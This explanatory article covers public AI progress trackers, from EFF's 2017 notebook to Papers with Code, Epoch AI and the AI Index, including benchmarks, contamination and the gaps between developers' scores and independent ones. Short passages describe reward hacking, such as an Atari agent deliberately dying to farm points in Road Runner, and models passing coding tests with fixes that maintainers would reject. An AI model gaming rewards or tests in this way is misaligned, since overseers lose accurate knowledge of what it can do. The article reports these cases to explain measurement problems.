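# Public Projects That Track AI Progress, from the EFF's Notebook to Today's Indices

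## What is a public AI progress tracker, and what is it for?

A public AI progress tracker collects the test results of AI systems over time and publishes them, so that people outside AI companies can see how fast the systems are improving. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in the United States, opened an early one in 2017. Projects that continue this work include Papers with Code, a website that lists the best published results in each branch of AI; the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University; and two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, which run their own tests on models. Each record is simple, consisting of a test, a system, a score and a date, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what a series of scores shows.

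### Tests, scores and records

Researchers compare AI systems with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of 43 research-level mathematics problems. The model may reason at length and run Python code, then must submit a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero.

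A benchmark's *metric* is the quantity it reports, here the percentage of problems solved. Some benchmarks have more than one. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, mentions a speech-recognition leaderboard that lists both word error rate and processing speed, so the most accurate system may not be the fastest.

The *state of the art* is the best result anyone has published on a benchmark up to a given date. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, it stood at 19% until January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Plotting these three results by date and connecting them with a line gives a *frontier curve*.

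A *human baseline* is the score, or the completion time, of people who do the same tasks as the AI. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives an example from about five years ago, when children between nine and 12 scored 60% on a set of simple arithmetic problems and an OpenAI model scored 55%. A baseline depends on who takes the test and how the tester scores it. When eight teams of people tried FrontierMath problems, about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* calls that figure too generous, because the AI model in the comparison had only one attempt, and estimates the baseline at 20–30%.

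A benchmark is *saturated* when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached this point in September 2026. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, and that Epoch had declared the test saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined.

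*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model the company tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. OpenAI compared this to students seeing an exam before they take it.

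### A frontier curve from five scores

Suppose that five systems have taken the same test. The scores are invented.

| Date | System | Score | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A | 40% | Yes, the first |
| June 2024 | B | 35% | No |
| January 2025 | C | 60% | Yes |
| August 2025 | D | 55% | No |
| January 2026 | E | 85% | Yes |

A tracker goes through the list in date order and keeps the highest score so far. In symbols, if system *i* scored *sᵢ* on date *tᵢ*, the state of the art on date *t* is the largest *sᵢ* for which *tᵢ* ≤ *t*. The curve starts at 40%, stays there for a year, jumps to 60%, stays there for another year and jumps to 85%. Some charts join the records with sloping lines instead, which puts the curve at 50% in July 2024, when the highest published score was still 40%.

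The curve leaves out systems B and D. The five scores average 55%, thirty points below the end of the curve, and a person who uses an ordinary product may well get something closer to the average than to the record. A running maximum can also only rise, so an inflated score stays on the curve until another system beats it or the tracker's maintainers delete it. Suppose C's training data had included some of the questions, and C would otherwise have scored 45%. D's 55% would then have been the real record in August 2025, but the chart does not show it.

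The curve also leaves out cost. If a sixth system matched E's 85% at a tenth of the price, the curve would not move. Something like this happened in September 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. A chart of records would not show that saving. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* proposes a wider criterion, under which an advance is anything that expands the Pareto surface. This is the set of systems that no rival can beat on performance or on some cost without doing worse on another measure. The paper counts development time as a cost.

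The curve also drops failed attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch ran an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, twice on the original 48 problems of Tier 4. Each run solved six problems (13%), but not the same six, and together the runs solved eight (17%). Both percentages describe the model fairly, but the first is the share solved in one run and the second is the share solved in at least one of two. A reader can't tell from a single dot on a chart how many tries it represents.

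Finally, the test itself may change between scores. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The next Tier 4 record, 88% for Claude Fable 5 in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, was set on the corrected version. The 50-point gain over GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old version partly reflects the corrections. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the old Tier 4's error rate at 40%, so even a perfect mathematician could expect only about 60% on it. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was therefore about 63% of the attainable score. By this rough correction, the gain is about 25 points, which is still very fast progress.

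### Four kinds of tracker

Trackers differ in what they do with scores, and the errors to look for differ accordingly.

Some trackers copy results from papers. Papers with Code is a familiar example. Niels, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, relaunched it in May 2026 and had about 3,000 results within roughly a week. Copying takes little effort and can cover results from decades ago, but the tracker also inherits any oddities in each paper's test conditions.

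Other trackers run the tests themselves. Epoch AI (2024) opened its Benchmarking Hub because, it said, the AI community often relies on the laboratories' own claims. The hub started with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions, and one of competition mathematics. It uses the same documented settings for every model and repeats most runs, 16 times for GPQA Diamond. It cannot cover models that a company keeps for internal use, and running a test oneself does not guarantee an accurate score. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its *scaffold* for SWE-bench Verified, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, and retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that performance improved significantly, which means the old scores had partly measured Epoch's own set-up.

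A third approach is to combine many scores into an index, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does for 264 models and 59 benchmarks. An index can outlast any single test, but its scores have no meaning by themselves.

The AI Index is a yearly report that summarises the whole field for people who don't follow leaderboards. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, has chapters on the economy, medicine, education and public opinion as well as technical performance. Its weakness is that its scores can go out of date before the next edition. The scores in the 2026 report date from early that year, and Tier 4 went from 31% to saturation between January and September.

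One organisation can do several of these jobs. Epoch's hub also copies scores from outside leaderboards, and the ECI draws on the hub.

### What the founders of trackers wanted

EFF launched its tracker to find out how much of the apparent progress in AI was real and how much was hype. It wanted to know which problems machine learning had solved, which were nearly solved and which remained very hard, but it could find no good single place to look up the state of the art. Stanford's project began the same year with a similar aim, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes it as an effort to bring rigour and transparency to the subject. Breadth helps a tracker separate progress from hype as much as accuracy does, because one result alone can be misleading. The project's 2026 report, for example, includes both a Google model's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical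 Olympiad and a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%.

The second purpose was early warning. EFF was mainly interested in policy. It wanted to learn which types of AI called for legal, political or technical safety work, and it argued that journalists, policymakers and users should be able to anticipate the risks rather than react to them.

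EFF's tracker was also meant to help researchers. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), the notebook that held its data, invited readers to look for problems that needed new datasets or metrics. An empty entry is as informative for this purpose as a full one, because it marks an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The notebook was also meant to supply material for other people's data projects, and this fourth purpose has grown the most. Epoch AI offers its scores for download, with details such as the computing power used to train each model, so that analysts can relate performance to its causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, proposes using such data to detect a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities, which some people expect if AI begins to automate AI research. Economists need tests that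 resemble paid work, and Epoch AI gives priority to outside benchmarks that capture economically valuable tasks.

These purposes conflict. A warning has to come quickly, even if it relies on a test that is only a month old and full of mistakes. A forecaster wants a long series of scores from one test under constant conditions, and correcting or retiring a benchmark interrupts that series. A researcher looking for open problems wants to see failures, which a chart of record scores leaves out.

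### Why a developer's announcement is not enough

Companies that build AI models publish test scores with nearly every release, often before anyone else can test the model. These announcements are also meant to sell the model, and the company chooses which tests to list first.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. These are remarkable scores. But a test on which a model scores 100% cannot show whether another model is just as good, and when Artificial Analysis ran its own set of tests it found Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top. (It also found Astra much cheaper to run, so the outside measurement was hardly unkind to OpenAI.)

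A developer and an outside tester can get different scores for the same model on the same test. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Epoch ran the test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take three points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, *GardenBench* (2026) cites a score of 71.8% from Google's paper on its Gemini models and 65.22% from outside researchers. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in settings, such as the wording of the prompt, which is a likelier explanation than dishonesty. It adds that testers often don't publish their settings, which makes the exact cause hard to find.

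It is difficult to say how often this happens, because most scores come from only one source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That small group may not be typical, since people have more reason to repeat a test whose result they doubt. The study also compared developers' reports with outside reports of the same results, looking for the settings a reader would need to repeat the test. Developers had supplied none of these settings, while outsiders had supplied 16.6%.

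There is some evidence that developers have manipulated benchmark results, not just reported them carelessly. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Meta has disputed accusations that it tuned special variants for leaderboards and trained on test data. One insider's remark about one release does not establish a general habit, but Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than makers of proprietary ones. Even without bad faith, there is reason not to rely on announcements. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that the popularity of leaderboards by itself rewards record-chasing and selective reporting.

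Announcements also make a poor time series because a company can switch tests at any time, sometimes for good reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because it had found contamination, and it recommended a different benchmark. Forecasters who were tracking OpenAI's official scores on that test have no results after that point.

Trackers still depend partly on AI companies. Stanford HAI assumes in its yearly report that the results companies publish are accurate. Epoch AI takes the scores for 14 of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones, from developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may have cherry-picked these scores, and relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike, to limit the effect. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch keeps the remaining problems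 private, which makes it possible to check whether access has raised the scores of OpenAI's models. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the gap could be due to chance.

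## How did the EFF collect and organise AI results?

EFF opened its AI Progress Measurement project on 20 June 2017. The tracker was a single web page, a Jupyter notebook that combined text with working code and the charts the code draws. Peter Eckersley, then EFF's chief computer scientist, and Yomna Nasser wrote it. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley called the project a pilot and asked machine-learning researchers for feedback and contributions. Two months after the launch, the notebook held more than 1,600 results. Nobody has updated it since 2017.

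### Why a civil-liberties group wanted the data

EFF works on privacy, civil liberties and innovation, and machine learning had already begun to affect all three. *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Eckersley, Gillula and Williams, 2017), submitted as evidence to a British House of Lords committee that September, compared modern surveillance with that of East Germany, which recruited one informant for every 6.5 citizens. Software that can analyse the data agencies already collect allows such surveillance with far less labour. The submission also raised concerns about algorithms that influence bail, sentencing and prices.

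Eckersley wanted to plan for "the real version of AI, as opposed to the speculative version", he said in an interview quoted in Strategic Study India's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that regulators would get much from a record of test results. According to Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence*, he thought they needed a broad grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than detailed measures of progress. That is probably right for an official who has one system to assess, but EFF was still choosing which kinds of AI to work on.

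The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, funded the work. Its *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016) records a $199,000 grant, awarded in November 2016 for preliminary work on policy questions related to AI progress, with Eckersley in charge. The two sides had been talking since at least May 2015, when, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015), they discussed topics ranging from government surveillance to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The notebook is similarly broad, covering both speech recognition and the problem of preventing an AI agent from copying itself without limit.

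### The collections it merged

Much of the data was already scattered across other people's websites and papers. Rodrigo Benenson kept a site of computer-vision results called "Are we there yet?", and Gabriel Synnaeve collected error rates in speech recognition. The Swedish Computer Chess Association rated chess programs. Katja Grace had studied algorithmic progress in six domains. Qi Wu and colleagues had surveyed systems that answer questions about pictures, and Eric Yuan had compared datasets for reading comprehension. Sarah Constantin had compiled a broader collection, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had compiled another.

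Eckersley and Nasser brought these into one format, partly with programs and partly by hand. One program copied Benenson's site, and they edited the output. For Atari games, they pasted tables from the PDFs of research papers into another program. Where no collection covered a subject, they read the papers themselves.

Combining collections can produce changes in a chart that don't reflect changes in AI. The notebook's chess table uses Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from results against other rated players, so a rating is only comparable with others on the same list. Most of the ratings come from the Swedish list, by way of Wikipedia, but some come from another list, CCRL. The table gives the program Rybka 1.1 a CCRL rating of 2,995 in May 2006 and Rybka 1.2 a Swedish rating of 2,902 that December, but the newer version is unlikely to have been 93 points weaker. The rating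 for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, comes from the question-and-answer site Quora. These faults hardly affect the long trend, from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,393 in 2017, but they would mislead anyone measuring progress over a year or two.

### Problems, metrics and measurements

The notebook arranges its data as a tree. A *problem* is an important ability, such as translation. It can have *subproblems*, which are simpler cases of it or things a system must be able to do first. A *metric* is one way of measuring progress on a problem, and a *measurement* is the score of one system on one metric at one time. Here is a single branch, slightly reworded:

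```
Problem: hold a sustained, probing conversation
    Subproblem: understand language and answer questions
        Metric: bAbI, 1,000 training examples
            Measurement: QRN, 9 December 2016, 90.1%
        Metric: bAbI, 10,000 training examples
            Measurement: QRN, 9 December 2016, 99.7%
```

The EFF used "metric" more broadly than usual, to mean a benchmark together with the quantity it reports, so one benchmark can have several metrics. SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford, has two, one for answers that match exactly and one that gives credit for partial overlap.

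This scheme starts with problems, so the tree can include one before anyone has a test for it. A leaderboard cannot list such a problem because it starts from a dataset.

Eckersley and Nasser also wrote that a metric should ideally take the form "software is able to learn to do X given training data of type ...". Most leaderboards record only how well a system does X. But a system that can learn a task from a hundred examples has an ability that a system needing a million lacks, even if both get the same score.

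Each problem can carry tags. Some name a subject, such as vision or safety. Three others compare the problem with human ability, which the authors called a "very arbitrary standard" but a familiar one. The tag "agi" means most capable people can do the task, so an AGI could do it too. "Super" means only the best people, or human organisations, can do it. "Verysuper" means neither people nor their organisations can currently do it.

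The authors explained some of their choices in comments. They tagged the problem of learning ethics from other people "agi" because most humans manage it. They withheld the tag from the problem of resisting *reward hacking*, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended, because humans resist this only partly, and they gave addiction as an example. Understanding scientific papers across many fields seemed superhuman to them because very few people can do it. They made little use of the upper tags. In August 2017, 27 problems had the "agi" tag and two had "super", while "verysuper" does not appear in the tally.

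### One result from paper to chart

bAbI is a reading test from Facebook with 20 types of simple reasoning question, such as where an object is after someone has carried it to another room. Researchers train a system on either 1,000 or 10,000 examples of each type, and the notebook treats these as separate metrics.

Take the paper on Query-Reduction Networks (QRN), a question-answering system from December 2016. It gives a score for each amount of training data. A contributor adds one line of code per score to the notebook's file of language results, with the date, the system's short name, the score and the paper. When someone runs the notebook, the code prints a table for each metric and draws both series on one chart in different colours. Four systems have scores in both series:

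| System | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MemN2N | 86.1% | 93.4% |
| DMN+ | 66.8% | 97.2% |
| QRN | 90.1% | 99.7% |
| EntNet | 89.1% | 99.5% |

QRN gets 0.3% of bAbI questions wrong when trained on 10,000 examples and 9.9% wrong when trained on 1,000. The EFF therefore marked the 10,000-example version as solved and the 1,000-example version as not solved. A single entry for bAbI would have hidden how much these systems depended on plentiful training data.

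In the 1,000-example series, a system called DMN reached 93.6% in June 2015 and no later entry beat it, while the record in the other series climbed almost to the maximum.

Some of these figures need care. The DMN+ score of 66.8% comes from the paper on QRN, a rival system. The first entry in the 10,000-example table is for a system labelled "1k + strong supervision", which had only 1,000 examples of each type, but its training data also marked which sentences contained the answer. Neither metric really fits this system, because the kind of data is as much a part of Y as the amount.

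In Eckersley and Nasser's table for ImageNet, a contest in which software identifies the objects in photographs, the error rate falls from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017. The largest drop, from 25.8% to 16.4%, came in October 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network. An entry from April 2015 has "withdrawn" in place of the system's name, but the table still includes its error rate of 4.6%. Anyone who plots the best result to date over time has to decide whether to count this entry. Without it, the lowest error rate stays at 7.4% until December 2015.

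### Rules for entering results

The EFF asked contributors to prioritise results that were at or near the best when published. It didn't make this a strict rule because it also wanted to see how the field as a whole was performing. The table for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, therefore has dozens of entries that set no record.

Dates needed more precise rules because researchers often post a preprint and revise it later, sometimes with better scores. If the score stays the same, contributors should use the date of the first version. If it improves, they should enter the first score with the first date, or both versions if each is interesting. Without these rules, a tracker could pair a new score with an old date, which would make progress look earlier than it was.

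Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly the first 100 measurements. From then on, they asked contributors to link to the exact version of a preprint, so that a link without a version number would mark an entry that still needed checking. Those first 100 or so measurements are only about 6% of the August total, but other dates are rough too. In the table for MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, all 17 results from before 2010 are dated 1 July. That date is probably a placeholder for papers where Eckersley and Nasser knew only the year, and it could be wrong by up to six months.

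The notebook had no equally firm rule about test conditions. Its table for the Atari game *Alien* lists scores of 3,069, 1,620 and 634 points for DQN, a game-playing system from DeepMind. The first score comes from DeepMind's original paper. The other two come from a later paper, which started the game either after up to 30 idle moves (1,620 points) or from a position that a human expert had reached (634 points). Short labels distinguish these two scores, but a reader who ignored the labels could mistake a change in conditions for a change in ability.

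Each table linked to its underlying file on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, and anyone could edit the file there and submit the change for approval. InfoQ's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Measuring Progress of Artificial Intelligence* reported in July 2017 that the project also welcomed data on training speed and efficiency, which it did not yet track. The code exported everything as JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read, though the EFF warned that the layout might change.

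### What the totals count

The notebook contained code that counted its contents. In a copy with results up to August 2017, Eckersley and Nasser had recorded 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements, and had marked 61 of the metrics as solved.

The large number of Atari games in the list makes AI's progress by 2017 look broader than it was. Of the 129 metrics, 61 are solved, or nearly half, but 58 of the 129 are Atari games, and 46 of those are solved. Outside Atari, 15 of 71 metrics are solved, or 21%. (One game seems to be in the list twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", both unsolved.) Problems tagged "agi" have 112 metrics, and half of them are solved, but only 10 of 54 are solved when the Atari games are excluded.

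Atari had many more entries than translation, which had three metrics, because researchers publish a separate score for every Atari game, not because anyone considered Atari more important. Any total taken from a tracker depends on how researchers report their results unless someone chooses weights for the entries.

"Solved" also had more than one meaning. For most metrics it referred to a system's score. For two of the solved metrics, which concerned bias in software that makes predictions about people, it meant that researchers had published a method for equalising certain error rates between groups. EFF still considered bias a problem, and in evidence to the House of Lords, Eckersley and colleagues described bias in systems already in use as a serious public policy problem.

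### Problems without a test

By the notebook's count, 34 of its 57 problems had no metric. That figure is a little too high because it includes ten general headings, such as "Vision", whose subproblems had metrics. The other 24 had no metric, either directly or through a subproblem.

Many of these were safety problems. Of the eleven problems tagged "safety", ten had no metric. The exception was detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, which matters for self-driving cars. It had five datasets, but the authors had not yet imported any results. Research on this task reports a trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms, and the authors had not yet decided how to put that on a scale. So none of the 1,636 measurements was for a problem tagged "safety".

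One of the untested problems was *safe exploration*, which is how a system could learn to avoid an action it has never taken. The authors noted that most people acquire this ability between childhood and adolescence. A system that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake to learn from it, but some mistakes are catastrophic the first time. The list also included interpretability, the problem of making any machine-learning system explain its decisions in a way people can understand.

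The notebook included an example of reward hacking but no measure of it. In the Atari game *Road Runner*, a learning agent may deliberately get itself killed to stay on the first level, where it can score more points than on the second. The notebook also lists *Road Runner* as solved, based on points. Scores alone don't show whether a system played the game properly or used a trick like this one, so a tracker that ranks systems by score will give credit for the trick.

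For other problems, the authors used tests they did not much trust. They tracked conversation with the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges question chatbots. The questions have to change each year, so a higher score could simply mean easier questions. The notebook suggests also giving each year's questions to earlier winners.

Eckersley and Nasser's list of common questions included when artificial general intelligence would arrive. They answered that they did not know and that the project was not meant to find out. They wanted to supply evidence for discussions about the state of the art in particular fields. This was sensible, because the data consisted of scores on separate tests, with no measure of how far any score was from general ability.

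EFF was slightly bolder in its evidence to the House of Lords. Eckersley and colleagues cited the project as showing rapid advances on a very wide range of problems, and stressed that the future pace was highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was "some possibility" of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years (2027 to 2047). They did not explain how they got from the data to those dates, and the notebook has no method for doing so, so the range is best read as informed judgement rather than a result of the project.

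### How the project ended

According to a notice on the archived page, the project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since. EFF keeps the page online for historical interest and warns readers not to treat it as current.

EFF has not documented a reason for stopping the project. The closest thing to an explanation is in the project's list of common questions, where the authors responded to people asking why a dataset was missing: "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" They wrote this to excuse gaps while the project was still running, so it does not establish why the work ended.

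The updates probably stopped for lack of continued support. The grant was for preliminary work, and the authors had hoped that a coalition of organisations would take over and make the project self-sustaining, but none seems to have formed. The table depended on people reading papers, so it fell behind new results once they stopped. This explanation is inferred from the project's design, and EFF has not confirmed it. Eckersley, who led the work, left EFF in 2018, according to its obituary of him. That September, the Partnership on AI (2018), an organisation concerned with the responsible use of AI, announced him as its first director of research. His departure may explain why nobody revived the notebook, but the updates had already stopped by then.

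Eckersley was still discussing his measurements of AI progress in October 2018, on the Rationally Speaking podcast episode *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence*. A year after the launch, Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* recommended the EFF's data as the dataset to use for forecasting trends in AI, though it was by then several months out of date. Economists later used the scores to estimate which occupations AI might affect.

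Papers with Code wrote a program, *sota extractor*, that converts EFF's results and those of several other collections into its own format, much as EFF had merged earlier collections. The program's documentation also describes a plan to extract results from papers automatically. Eckersley and Nasser had listed that task in their notebook as an AI problem that still had no measurements.

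## Which projects took over, and how do they get their numbers?

Several projects took over from the EFF's notebook. Papers with Code went on copying results from papers until 2025, and an engineer at Hugging Face has since revived the project. Epoch AI runs tests itself, Arena asks the public to vote on models' answers, and Stanford's AI Index gathers other people's measurements. Their figures look alike on a chart but are prone to different kinds of error.

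### Copying scores from papers

Papers with Code stored each result as a record of its task, dataset, metric and value. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition model: image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844. This means the model's first guess was right for 84.4% of the pictures. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if any of five guesses is right, was 97.1%. Each combination of task, dataset and metric has its own leaderboard, so these two values belong on different ones.

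Volunteers read the papers and entered the results. Kardas and colleagues, some of whom were from the project, called this work laborious and error-prone. The workload was also growing. Researchers posted more than 33,000 machine-learning papers in 2019, and the number had been rising by about 50% a year.

They tried to automate the job with a program called AxCell. It starts with a paper's source file, which is easier for a program to read than the finished PDF, and picks out the tables that contain results. It labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, a model and so on. It then uses the caption and the surrounding text to match each number to an existing leaderboard, and keeps only the paper's best result for that leaderboard. On a test set from Papers with Code, 37.4% of the complete records it extracted were correct, and it found 23.2% of the records that human annotators had entered.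 AxCell wasn't accurate enough to run unsupervised, so the site used it to suggest results to human reviewers.

Such programs commonly keep only the best result. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, point out that a paper presenting two methods usually gets one row and that negative results are left out. They recommend extracting every result, with details such as the model's design and settings. The tables would be harder to read, but they would include the results that a frontier curve omits.

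Missing test conditions are a more serious problem, because two papers can report the same metric on the same dataset but test their systems differently. Kardas and colleagues mention ten papers on language modelling, all submitted to one conference in 2018. Each compared its new system with the best older system, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The papers' scores for that older system differed by more than 50 points. A new method looks like a big advance when it is compared with a weak version of the older system, and readers can't detect this from a table that copies only the final scores.

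Facebook, now Meta, bought Papers with Code in December 2019. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) described it as a free, community-driven resource. It grew to more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera, an online-course company. Meta closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* by CodeSOTA, a rival service.

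The revived site, which opened in May 2026, uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards. Niels checked the results himself at the start. According to him, when someone submits a paper, AI adds the task labels, the link to the code and the scores. The site began with models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, so its early coverage reflects the contents of that library as much as the state of the field.

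Today's models read tables far better than AxCell did, but neither they nor people can recover a test condition that isn't in the paper. The new site partly deals with this by recording the scaffold for some coding benchmarks, where the scaffold matters most.

### How far can developers' own scores be trusted?

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its own results with the published scores.

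| Model | Published score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. The ten-point gap it had found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore looks unusual.

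The comparison could not have detected a small bias, though, because Epoch's scores have a standard error of two to three points. A single gap would have to reach roughly four to six points to be significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's. The largest shortfall is for Mistral, whose published score came from an outside evaluator. For the other seven models, the published score is higher by 1.1 points on average. If that difference reflects exaggeration, it is too small to matter on a chart of progress over several years.

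GPQA Diamond is also easy to repeat, because it consists of 198 multiple-choice questions. Testers have to make many more decisions when a model works on a task for an hour with tools.

### Running the tests

Epoch AI opened its Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024 and rebuilt it a few months later. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that the hub uses Inspect, a free testing program from the British government. Inspect sends each question to the model, scores the reply and saves the prompt, reply and score. Epoch publishes the average of its repeated runs with a margin of error.

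Even a simple scoring rule can push a model's score below chance. Random guessing should score 25% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes this to poor formatting in the model's answers. The scoring program searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter and gives no points for a correct answer in any other form.

Testers write different prompts and choose different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a trial with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which the average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on these settings. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain a spread that wide. Prompts mattered more with older models, and they still matter more on complicated tasks.

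A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. The model stays the same, but it may get different tools, such as a text editor as well as a command line. A jump on a chart may therefore come from a better scaffold around an old model.

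Epoch considers two approaches defensible. Testers can use one simple scaffold for every model if they want to compare models, or each company's best product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, if they want to know the most that AI can do. The second approach makes the comparison between models less fair.

A model's score can depend on its token budget, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows two million tokens of new text and 20 million of text the model has already processed. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. Epoch has rarely seen a model reach these limits, but tighter ones can ruin a score. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and some companies that sell access to it allow fewer.

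A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem has an expected score of 60% with one attempt. If it gets three attempts and one success is enough, the expected score is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. Averaging several runs, as Epoch does, makes the score more precise without raising it.

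A model's score can also depend on how the tester gets access to it. Many outside testers rent open-weight models from hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some of these companies cut answers short or return nothing. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its own model's score on a customer-service test changed by 23 percentage points depending on which interface the tester used. These faults are most common with new models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish scores on the day of release.

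The main weakness of running your own tests is that the results only hold for the settings you chose. To address this, Epoch publishes its settings and keeps results from different versions separate. After it upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it removed the older scores from the default chart. It also discloses that it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another version of the test by 0.1.

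Saved runs also let other people ask new questions. METR took fixes by five models from Epoch's records and paid four maintainers of the software to review them for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would not have accepted many of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests. METR could not have done this with only a table of percentages. Epoch is less open about FrontierMath, where it shows the model's work on only ten public problems, because publishing the rest would reveal the questions.

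Careful testing cannot make scores reliable if the benchmark itself is compromised. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, partly because some tests check for details that the problem description leaves out. Epoch AI still publishes the scores but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Collecting votes

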